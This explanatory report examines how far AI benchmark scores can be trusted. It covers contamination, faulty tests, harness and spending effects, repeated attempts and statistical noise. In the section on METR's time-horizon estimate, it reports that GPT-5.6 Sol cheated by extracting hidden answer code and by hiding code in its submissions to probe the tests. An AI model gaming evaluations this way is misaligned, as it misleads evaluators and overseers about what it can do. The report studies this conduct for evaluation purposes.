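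Comparing familiar and unfamiliar questions within an old test is riskier. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a study of HumanEval and MBPP that found performance gaps of 32% to 62.5% between the questions most and least similar to training data. Some of that gap may be due to difficulty, because common problems tend to be easy. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have duplicates.

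ConStat, the method that Dekoninck and colleagues developed, corrects for differences in difficulty. It requires a reference benchmark, which may be a reworded version of the original, a set of newly generated questions, or a different test of the same ability. The researchers run a group of reference models on both benchmarks and fit a curve, *H*, that converts a score on the reference benchmark into the expected score on the original. The estimated effect of contamination is the difference between the actual and expected scores:

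δ = S(original) − H(S(reference))

In one example, a model scores 60% on the reference benchmark. Models with that score normally get 37% on the original, but this one gets 72%, so the gap, δ, is 35 points. Repeating the calculation on random resamples of the questions and the reference models shows whether chance could explain the gap.

Dekoninck and colleagues tested the method on 61 models that they had deliberately contaminated and detected the contamination in all but one. For two well-known models of the time, they estimated that contamination had added about 8 points to Mistral 7B's score of 39% on GSM8K and about 7 points to Llama 3 70B's score of 69% on ARC, a science test. They found no sign that either model depended on the exact wording of the questions.

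A poor choice of reference benchmark can produce a false alarm. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, seemed to score 36 points too high on GSM8K when the reference was MathQA, probably because GSM8K let the model write out its reasoning while MathQA required an immediate answer. ConStat also measures contamination only relative to the reference models. If every model has seen the same leaked questions, the curve already includes the effect and ConStat misses it. The method is therefore better suited to comparing models than to checking whether a whole generation has really improved.

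Other statistical methods use the probabilities that a model assigns to each piece of text, which tend to be higher for text it has seen. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three recent methods of this kind, mostly on models whose training data could be checked. Only 201 of 335 verdicts (60%) were correct. One method needs a comparison set that closely resembles the test but that the model has never seen, and it raised false alarms when the two sets differed. Another failed because benchmarks are too small for it. In one experiment, the third method flagged every dataset, whether or not the model had trained on it, and so was right exactly half the time.

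Later training can make contamination even harder to detect. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) examines ten detection methods and concludes that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers, conceals earlier contamination. A developer's statement that it found no contamination is therefore weak evidence unless the developer explains what it searched for and where. Zarzecki and colleagues consider open records of the training data the most reliable basis for such a claim.

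### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified had both leaked answers and faulty tests. OpenAI released it in August 2024, after experts reviewed 1,699 programming tasks and selected 500. By early 2026, progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. In February, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and urged other developers to do the same.

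OpenAI's engineers examined the 138 tasks that its model o3 failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of these tasks had serious flaws. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a particular implementation, such as a function name that the instructions never mentioned. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the instructions left out, and another 5.1% had other problems. Since OpenAI chose these tasks because o3 struggled with them, the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

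To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task, with up to 15 turns to draw out what they remembered. GPT-5.2 reproduced one original fix exactly from a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recalled the details of a fix from little more than the task's identification number. These examples prove that the models had seen some of the material, but OpenAI does not say how many tasks they remembered or how many points this added to their scores.

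The flawed tests lower scores and the leaked fixes raise them, so the net error is unknown. Suppose a model passes 400 of the 500 tasks, including 31 of the 82 with flawed tests. If its code for the other 51 was also good, it should have passed 451 tasks, or 90%. But if it passed those 31 and a fifth of the other 369 only from memory, it would otherwise have passed only about 295, or 59%.

A model that has memorised the original fix can pass even an overly strict test, so the flawed tests give contaminated models an advantage over clean ones. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it mentioned an option that was missing from the instructions and linked it to a later version of the software. A programmer who knew that software well might have guessed the same, so not every such pass is evidence of a leaked answer.

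OpenAI concluded that further gains on the benchmark no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real programming ability, though it still described the benchmark as a strong signal of progress in the period after its release. SWE-bench Pro, which briefly replaced the benchmark, showed fewer signs of contamination at the time.

Developers now sometimes disclose the problem. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's of Claude Opus 4.7 both included footnotes about memorisation on coding benchmarks. He argues that every leaderboard should publish its audit results and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. If a model keeps its lead on that subset, contamination is less likely to explain the lead.

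### What the remedies cost

Each of the main remedies blocks some routes and leaves others open:

| Remedy | What it prevents | What can still go wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private questions | Training on copies or paraphrases of the test | The source material may be public, or the questions may follow a familiar template | Outsiders cannot check the questions |
| Questions written after training ended | Training on the test, or on later events that reveal the answers | New questions may resemble old ones, and a model may find answers online during the test | Authors must keep writing questions, and scores from different editions are hard to compare |
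| Unpublished research problems | Recall of a published solution | Closely related results may be public | Suitable problems are scarce, and experts may have to judge the answers |

Private tests require a lot of trust. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results, a process OpenAI says takes considerable resources. Companies also report scores on internal tests that outsiders can't see. Ganhotra cites OpenAI's Expert-SWE, on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% and its predecessor 68.5%. Secrecy may have kept those tasks out of the training data, but it also prevents outsiders from checking them for errors like those in SWE-bench Verified.

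Fresh questions are easier to inspect because the authors can publish them after the test. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench both add new questions regularly. This works well for comparing models tested on the same edition, but it makes the pace of progress harder to measure, because a change in scores between editions may reflect a change in difficulty. Running older models on the new edition would help.

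An easier safeguard is to report the model's score on a second benchmark from the same field. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend choosing one on which the model already scores well above chance. If the score rises on the main benchmark but not on the second, the model may have improved only at the type of question in the main benchmark.

### Success on problems nobody had solved

Some sceptics use contamination to dismiss benchmark evidence altogether. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible. They attribute high benchmark scores to training data that contains much of the test material, and stress that contamination can rarely be ruled out.

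If a model proves a mathematical statement that nobody had proved before, and experts or proof-checking software confirm the proof, the model cannot have memorised it. One such case is enough to refute the claim that models only repeat answers from their training data.

Solving an open problem shows that a model hadn't seen the answer only if the problem really was unsolved. A solution may sit unnoticed in an old paper, or follow easily from a published result in another field. Finding that solution would still be useful, but it would show a different ability from inventing a proof. A thorough literature search is therefore part of the evidence that the model invented its proof.

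A genuine discovery is evidence only of the level of capability a model has reached. If the developer tried hundreds of problems and announced only the successes, the discovery doesn't show how often the model succeeds. The model's other scores may also still be contaminated, since a model that proves a new theorem may have memorised fixes from SWE-bench Verified. Previously unsolved problems are also poorly suited to measuring the pace of progress, because once someone publishes a solution, later models may train on it.

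The reply also does not settle the larger dispute. Landgrebe and Smith's main argument concerns open-ended situations such as conversation, where conditions keep changing. A new proof is strong evidence that contamination does not explain everything, but it provides little evidence of how well a model would perform in those situations.

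## Checking how the test was run

A developer can raise a model's score considerably by changing the conditions of the test and leaving the model alone. Before comparing two scores on the same benchmark, a reader should check that these conditions match:

- the harness, including the tools it offers and how much of its own earlier work the model can see;
- the prompt (the wording of the instructions) and the randomness setting;
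- the reasoning effort, a setting on many models that controls how much they work through a problem before they answer;
- the number of attempts at each task, and how the evaluator combined them;
- the limits on time, money and length of output;
- access to the internet, or to files that might contain the answers;
- the company that ran the model on its servers, and the software interface through which the evaluator reached it;
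- the rule for attempts in which the model cheated.

Some benchmarks also use a second model to grade the answers or to play a customer. Epoch AI warns that the choice of second model can noticeably change the score, so it has to match too.

An announcement rarely reports all of these conditions, and a missing detail is not a reason to reject the score. Some conditions hardly affect the results of some tests, while others can turn a poor result into a nearly perfect one.

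### Prompts, providers and internet access

On a simple question-and-answer test, the prompt may make little difference to the score. Epoch AI varied the prompt wording and the randomness setting for the open model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond. Average scores differed by up to six points, but repeated runs with identical settings varied by about as much. Epoch AI also found that the scores developers report on this test agree with those from independent runs.

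Prompts matter more when the model works as an agent, because they are part of the harness. Changing the harness alone moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 15 points. Epoch AI reports that harnesses especially affect weaker models, so a better harness may narrow the gap between two models as well as raise both scores.

The company that serves the model can also affect the result, mainly for open models, which many companies offer on their own servers. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers, four times each, and found differences between providers for every model. Some providers cut answers off before their advertised limits. In one case, requests that reached Amazon's service through an intermediary lost the reasoning-effort setting, so the low, medium and high settings all performed the same.

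Most of these faults lower scores, and Epoch AI found them more often with a newer model, GLM-4.6, than with established ones. An independent score from the week of a model's release may therefore be too low. But the experiment probably exaggerates the errors in Epoch AI's published results, because it counted failed requests as wrong answers, whereas Epoch AI normally makes sure that no failed requests remain in the results it uses for its public rankings.

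The software interface affects closed models' scores too. OpenAI reports a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer interface, much less than the 23 points MiniMax reported on tau-bench.

Internet access tends to raise scores, and evaluators who block websites that carry the answers have to keep finding more to block. The 14-point drop in Cursor's experiment on SWE-bench Pro gives an idea of the size of the effect, although Cursor also hid the projects' history.

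### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 shows how much a harness can change a score. The model plays puzzle games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people.

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long histories with a method that OpenAI designed. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort:

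| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

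The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. The Provider Adapter scored 36 points higher than the Standard harness when both ran at maximum effort, and 45 points higher when both ran at high effort. With the Standard harness, the same model scored from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on reasoning effort, but effort made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter. An effect measured with one harness may therefore not apply to another.

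OpenAI had found something similar with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It reports that the official harness at the time deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output.

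The Standard score shows how models compare when they all use the same minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter score shows how well Astra can play with the memory features its developer built for it. Someone choosing between models from different companies might start with the Standard score, while someone who wants to know what Astra can do in OpenAI's own products would learn more from the Provider Adapter score.

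People disagree about which is fairer. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games through the simple interface. OpenAI objects that its models were trained to work with access to their earlier reasoning, and that ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex both preserve it. The same harness can therefore disadvantage one model more than another. But if the harness is tailored to each model, developers may adjust it until the score on that test goes up. There is less reason to suspect this of the two settings, since OpenAI already used them in its products.

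The clearest mistake is to compare scores from different harnesses. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claimed that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, news reports, including TNW's own, compared this with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness. That comparison gives a gap of 92 percentage points, but the gap is 55 points when both models use the Standard harness.

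A fair comparison with the developer's memory features would need Sol's score with those features on the same games. They roughly tripled Sol's score on the public games. If they had also tripled its 7.8% here, Sol would have scored about 23%, some 77 points behind Astra. This is only a rough guess, but Astra's lead is very large on any of these figures, even though the mixed comparison exaggerated it.

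### When several attempts count as one success

The number of attempts can affect a score as much as the harness does. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a task on each attempt, the chance that five independent attempts all fail is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the chance of at least one success is about 83%. A company that allowed its old model one attempt and its new model five could report a rise from 30% to 83% without having improved the model.

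Whether the 83% is meaningful depends on what happens to the failed attempts. A mathematician with proof-checking software can discard four bad proofs and keep the good one, so one success is enough. The same is true for a programmer whose tests reliably identify working code. An attacker trying to break into a computer system may also need to succeed only once, so the best of many attempts is a sensible measure of some security risks.

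The 83% is misleading if only the benchmark's answer key can identify the successful attempt. A person who gets five different answers to a medical question and can't tell which is right is no better off than with one. A later success also doesn't help much if an earlier attempt has already sent the wrong payment or deleted a customer's files.

Many real checks lie between these extremes. For example, a user's test might accept every correct program but also 10% of the wrong ones, and the user might take the first program that passes. Each attempt would then have a 30% chance of producing a correct program and a 7% chance of producing a wrong one that passes. Over five attempts, the user would end up with a correct program 73% of the time, a wrong one 17% of the time, and nothing 10% of the time. The benchmark score would still be 83%, because a task counts as solved if any of the five programs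 is correct.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and that every task is equally hard. A model that scores 30% on average might solve the same three tasks in ten every time and never solve the rest, in which case five attempts would give the same 30% as one. Measuring how much repetition helps requires running the repeated attempts and reporting the results for each task.

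### Two or five solutions on FrontierMath Erdős

FrontierMath Erdős is a benchmark of unsolved mathematics problems that Paul Erdős posed or studied. A model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check the proof. The benchmark has results both from runs with a fixed budget and from a looser series of attempts.

According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the most impressive mathematical results from AI had come from inside AI companies, which disclosed little about how they obtained them, so outsiders did not know how many problems a company had tried or what it had spent. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore tested five models on the same 68 problems in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Each model had one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours of working time. The models had no internet access but could search an offline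 collection of mathematics papers.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems (3%). GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. All the unsuccessful attempts ran out of budget, so a score of zero means only that the model produced no checked proof within the limits, not that it would have failed with more money.

Writing the proof in Lean may also use up much of the budget. When an OpenAI model settled another of Erdős's problems, its written proof was 18 pages long, but the later Lean version had 1.2 million lines. A model could therefore have the right mathematical idea and still score zero on this benchmark.

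Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and some changes to the harness. Including the original run, Astra solved 5 of the 68 problems at least once. The total cost was more than $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run alone.

The costs suggest that larger budgets, more than repeated attempts, explain the three extra solutions. Astra solved its original two problems in every attempt (six out of six and four out of four) and never spent more than $271 on a solution. The successful attempts on the other three cost between $363 and $1,384 each, so the $300 limit would have stopped all of them. Luck still played some part, because Astra solved one of the three in two out of four attempts and each of the others in one out of three.

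The results also show why it is unsafe to treat every problem as equally hard. Astra succeeded in 14 of its 192 attempts, or about 7%. If every problem had offered that chance on each attempt, Astra would have solved about a dozen of them at least once. Instead it solved five, and all 172 attempts at the others failed.

Astra solved 2 of these problems in a single attempt costing up to $300. Only this figure should be compared with the other models' results, since those models did not receive the extra attempts. Astra has solved 5 in total, counting runs with more money, more attempts and a varying set-up. A mathematician who cares about the solutions has good reason to prefer the total, but Epoch AI keeps it out of the benchmark score.

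Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives a still higher count, listing 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. The list includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI and at any cost. It shows which problems are no longer open, but does not measure how often a particular model succeeds.

Even two benchmarks from the same institute can have different rules. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a separate collection of open problems on which models get four runs per problem, a web search tool and a limit on output length instead of a dollar limit. Reports should not present percentages from the two tests side by side as if they measured the same thing.

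### How higher spending can look like a better model

A developer can spend more on a test by using a larger model, letting it reason for longer, or running more attempts. If spending rises with every release, a chart of the best scores over time combines the effect of better models with the effect of higher spending.

Suppose last year's model scored 50% at a cost of $1 per task and would have scored 65% at $10. This year's model scores 70% at $10. The announcement reports a 20-point rise, from 50% to 70%, but spending $10 per task on last year's model would have gained 15 of those points, so the improvement at equal cost is 5 points.

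That smaller figure could make the new model look less impressive than it is. If the new model can reach 65% for $2 per task, that score now costs a fifth of what it did. For a company with thousands of tasks, this may matter more than the extra 5 points. A fair account of progress therefore needs scores at several levels of spending, so that readers can see how much scores have risen at a given price and how far the price of a given score has fallen.

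Gundlach and colleagues made the second kind of comparison in *The Price of Progress* (November 2025). They argued that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had depended on more expensive models, but they also estimated that the price of reaching a given score had fallen by a factor of roughly five to ten each year. Record scores therefore partly reflected higher spending, but spending could not explain all of the progress.

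Readers need the actual cost of each run because a higher reasoning setting does not always cost more. With the Standard harness on ARC-AGI-3, Astra's best score came from its cheapest run, which used the maximum effort setting. The runs with the Provider Adapter harness cost even less. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses at the same effort level, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write).

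A dollar limit is also an imperfect way to make tests equal. Epoch AI charges each model's work on FrontierMath Erdős at its developer's standard prices, so $300 buys less computing from an expensive model than from a cheap one. If a developer halved its prices, the same model could do twice as much work within the limit and might solve more problems. Customers would benefit, but the model would not have become better at mathematics.

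Higher spending is a much smaller problem for a claim about what a model can do than for a claim about how fast models are improving. If a model proves a theorem for $1,384, the proof is just as valid as one that cost $47. The price does affect whether the ability is useful and how soon many people will have it.

### What to do with runs in which the model cheated

Models sometimes pass a test in a way the evaluators did not intend, and the evaluators then have to decide how to count the result. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, faced this problem in June 2026 when it was estimating the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. Time horizon here means how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes 50% of the time.

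METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment, or using a strategy that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. On another, it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the tests it had to pass. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness.

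The estimate depends on how METR counts those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave the attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure. The 11.3 hours is therefore an estimate of how long a task Sol can complete while keeping to the rules, which matters to anyone who wants to hand work to the model. As an estimate of ability, it may be too low, since Sol might have been able to solve honestly some of the tasks on which it cheated. It may also be too high, because METR can mark down only the cheating it detects.

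The figure of over 270 hours measures how long a task Sol can pass by any means, including cheating. Finding a hidden answer takes some skill, which someone worried about computer security might want to measure, but it is a different skill from writing the software the task asked for. The figure is also far beyond the range in which METR considers its task set reliable.

The 71-hour estimate is based only on the attempts in which METR did not catch Sol cheating, and these may not be typical of the whole test. Several of the long tasks that would have been most informative had no attempts left, which is why the confidence interval runs from 13 hours to more than a year of continuous work.

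How cheating is scored can change a model's rank as well as its score. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. If cheating counted as success, Sol would appear far ahead of both. A fair comparison would apply one rule to all three models and check each equally carefully for cheating, because undetected cheating is counted as success.

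Evaluators can also influence how often a model cheats. METR believes that the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of the tasks affect the rate. If one evaluator clearly forbids looking at the hidden tests and another doesn't mention it, the same model may cheat more often for the second evaluator, and the two scores will differ even if both count cheating as failure.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. It looked instead at other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared and at the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. That conclusion fits poorly with a time horizon of more than 270 hours, but it does not show that 11.3 hours is correct.

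The difficulty extends beyond one model. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's later update on public models, described the abilities most relevant to AI research as increasingly hard to measure. When a model cheats often, a reader should look for the number of attempts affected and the result under each rule for scoring them. If the results still show progress when every detected case of cheating counts as a failure, the progress can't have come from those cases.

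## Checking that a difference is larger than the noise

The invented company's new model solved 370 of the 500 coding tasks, and its predecessor solved 350. Even if every task is sound, no answers leaked and both models were tested under the same conditions, the 20-task gap could be due to chance.

### Where chance enters

A model's score depends partly on which questions the test happens to contain. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. People usually want to know how well a model would do on that whole population, and it might score slightly higher or lower on another 500 tasks of the same kind.

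Results also vary between runs. In an extreme case from *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of office work with business software, the same Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense claim task in one run and 0.10 in another.

Grading adds noise when the grader is inconsistent. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* warns of significant uncertainty when language models act as judges, since a judge may accept an answer once and reject the same answer later. In contrast, a faulty test that always rejects a correct solution biases every run in the same direction, so the standard error does not include this bias and repeating the test does not reveal it.

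Which of these sources of noise matter depends on the claim. On most tests, people care about the underlying ability, so the choice of questions adds uncertainty. But a mathematician who wants to know how many of the 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős a model can solve cares only about those 68, so the choice of questions adds none. Wang (2025) makes this exception for important open problems in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*.

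### The same gap, with and without pairing

For a score *p* on *n* independent questions, each marked right or wrong, the standard error is:

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If an old model scores 70% on 500 tasks and a new model scores 74%, each score has a standard error of about 2 points. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of cases. It extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so the old model's interval runs from about 66% to 74%.

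If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, or about 2.8 points. The interval for the four-point gap would then run from −1.6 to 9.6 points. Since the interval includes zero, the test could not show that the new model is better.

But that calculation treats the models as if they had taken different exams. They took the same one, so it is possible to compare them task by task. Suppose both models solved 330 tasks and both failed 110. Of the remaining 60, the new model alone solved 40 and the old model alone solved 20. The paired standard error is:

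√((60/500 − 0.04²) / 500) ≈ 1.5 points

The interval now runs from about 1 to 7 points, so the new model is clearly ahead. A fair coin tossed 60 times would split at least as unevenly as 40 to 20 only about 1% of the time.

Pairing helps because an easy set of tasks raises both scores and a hard set lowers both. Subtracting one model's result from the other's on each task removes this shared effect. The benefit is smaller when the models disagree more often. If they had disagreed on 120 tasks, with 70 going to the new model and 50 to the old, the gap would still be four points, but the standard error would be 2.2 points and the interval would include zero. Readers cannot distinguish these cases from the two percentages alone, which is a good reason for companies to publish results for each task.

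Miller shows how much this can matter with two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points on HumanEval and 2.7 on MGSM, a mathematics test in several languages, while Galleon leads by 2.5 points on MATH, another mathematics test. Only Galleon's lead is hard to explain by chance, even though counting wins would favour Dreadnought. MATH has 5,000 questions, while HumanEval has only 164 and MGSM repeats the same problems in translation.

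### Questions that come in groups

The standard error formula assumes the questions are independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage may get several of its questions wrong, so each question provides less new information than the formula assumes.

Miller's correction adds a term for questions in the same group (a "cluster"):

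SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/*n*²) Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*)

Here *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are the scores on two different questions, *s̄* is the average score, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of questions in the same group. If the model tends to get whole groups right or wrong, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. If results within a group are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

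Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that the correction raised the standard error on DROP from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has ten versions of each of its 250 problems, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by only a tenth.

Coding tasks can also form groups, because many may come from the same software project. A model that knows one project well could win several tasks at once. If grouping raised the paired standard error in the invented example from 1.5 to about 2 points, the four-point gap would no longer be clearly larger than the noise.

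### What a small test can and cannot show

A score of 70% on a 30-question contest has a standard error of about 8 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 54% to 86%. Each question is worth 3.3 points.

Even this interval is doubtful when a benchmark is small, because the usual method of calculating it relies on the central limit theorem, a result about averages of many observations. In the position paper *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that this method estimates uncertainty poorly on small benchmarks. For example, the formula gives a score of 30 out of 30 a standard error of zero, although a model that truly solves 90% of such questions would get all 30 right about 4% of the time.

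Small tests can also hide real progress. Miller calculates that a test needs 969 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of three points between two models, given plausible assumptions about how similar the models are and no variation between runs. In another example, the smallest difference that a test with 198 questions, the same number as GPQA-Diamond, can detect with the same reliability is 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten.

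Finding "no significant difference" on a small test is therefore weak evidence that two models are equally good. A sceptic who concludes from it that the models are equal makes as big a mistake as a company that treats a three-point gain on 30 questions as proof of improvement.

### How much results vary between runs

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation on SWE-bench Verified. They tested three open models with two harnesses and two randomness settings, and ran each combination ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Across the ten runs of the same combination, the highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Two attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text, and these small early differences led to different solutions.

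The standard deviation between runs, which measures how far a typical run falls from the average, was often about 1.5 points. At that level, two runs of one model would differ by four points or more about 6% of the time, and would have different outcomes on roughly 110 of the 500 tasks. The invented models had different outcomes on only 60, so they must vary less between runs. For agents as variable as the ones measured here, a four-point gain in a single run would be inconclusive even with pairing. Bjarnason and colleagues warn that gains of two or three points may be noise.

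Scores still varied with the randomness setting at zero, partly because of rounding and the way servers process requests together. Setting it to zero also lowered the average score of one model, DeepSWE-preview, from 31.4% to 20.4% with one of the harnesses. Miller advises against changing the setting just to reduce noise, since this alters the model's behaviour.

A better remedy is to run the test several times and average the results for each question. Miller calculates that if difficulty is spread evenly across the questions, two answers per question cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and four cut it by half. In that case, repeats can cut the variance by at most two thirds, because they don't reduce the part that comes from the choice of questions. For the same reason, five attempts at each of 500 tasks do not count as 2,500 separate tasks.

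Averaging over many answers can reduce the noise in a score. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), each score averaged 32 answers to each of the 30 questions in the 2024 AIME exam, and repeated scores had a standard deviation of only 0.7 to 1.2 points. That is precise enough to compare models on those 30 questions, but it does not show how they would do on another year's exam.

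### Which claimed gains survived repeated testing

In early 2025, many research groups announced training methods that improved small models at mathematics, often citing AIME scores as evidence. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested how reliable those scores were in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. They ran nine small open models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a run's random choices. Scores for the same model varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024, which has 30 questions, and by up to 13 points on AMC 2023, which has 40.

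They then retested a larger group of models under standard conditions, with settings tuned for each model. Each AIME score below is an average of ten runs:

| Model | Training added to the starting model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | None (starting model) | 28.7% | 22.3% |
| Open-RS2 | Reinforcement learning | 31.3% | 22.7% |
| STILL-3 | Reinforcement learning | 34.7% | 24.0% |
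| FastCuRL | Reinforcement learning | 36.3% | 27.0% |
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | 37.0% | 30.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | None (starting model) | 12.3% | 7.3% |
| OpenThinker | Supervised fine-tuning | 30.5% | 26.0% |

Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement in the Open-RS models, whose developers had reported gains of 10% to 15% on several tests. They also found none in STILL-3, and judged that FastCuRL's gain on the 2024 exam did not clearly carry over to the 2025 exam. Among the models trained from R1-Distill with reinforcement learning, only DeepScaleR's improvement held up across the benchmarks.

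Other gains were larger than the noise. OpenThinker, which was trained by supervised fine-tuning (here, training on worked solutions from stronger models), scored more than twice as high as its starting model on both exams. Open Reasoner Zero, which used reinforcement learning on a different starting model, beat the version tuned by that model's own developer on five of six tests.

The verdict on STILL-3 may be too harsh. Its AIME 2024 scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 5.5 points, compared with 4.8 for the starting model. But averaging ten runs of each model reduces the standard error of the six-point gap to about 2.3 points, so the gain on those 30 questions is probably real. On AIME 2025 the gap was only 1.7 points, which variation between runs could easily explain, so there is little sign of a broader improvement in mathematics.

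These results cast doubt on many claims of small gains in small models, but they are not evidence that the much larger gains of frontier models are noise.

A claim that a training method works needs a further check, because training also involves chance. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that repeating the same training recipe with different seeds produced about twice as much variation as the usual error bar would suggest. The study of self-distillation found a standard deviation of only 0.3 points over three training runs, so the amount of variation differs greatly between cases. Someone choosing between two finished models can ignore variation between training runs.

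### When a company picks the best of many

Suppose a company builds ten equally good variants of a model and measures each with a standard error of 2 points. If it publishes only the best score, that score will be about 3 points too high on average, because the largest of ten random errors is on average about 1.5 standard errors above zero. The published confidence interval will not account for this, since it is calculated as if the company had tested only one variant.

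If the company did the same with its previous model, both scores are inflated and the comparison may still be fair. But if it tried one variant last year and ten this year, three points of the apparent progress come from picking the best variant.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined this problem on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into chess-style ratings. The paper found that some companies could test several variants privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4.

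"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that two identical copies of one model, submitted to Chatbot Arena, received ratings of 1052 and 1069. Four other models ranked between them, even though the gap was due to chance. In a simulation, choosing the best of several variants raised the rating much more, but the paper's figures for this gain are inconsistent. It gives about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.

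The site's operators dispute the size of the effect. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* notes that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, and objects that the simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation. LMArena estimates the boost at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to fade as new votes arrive. It also argues that helping companies find their best model is useful, and that its policy lets any developer submit several variants.

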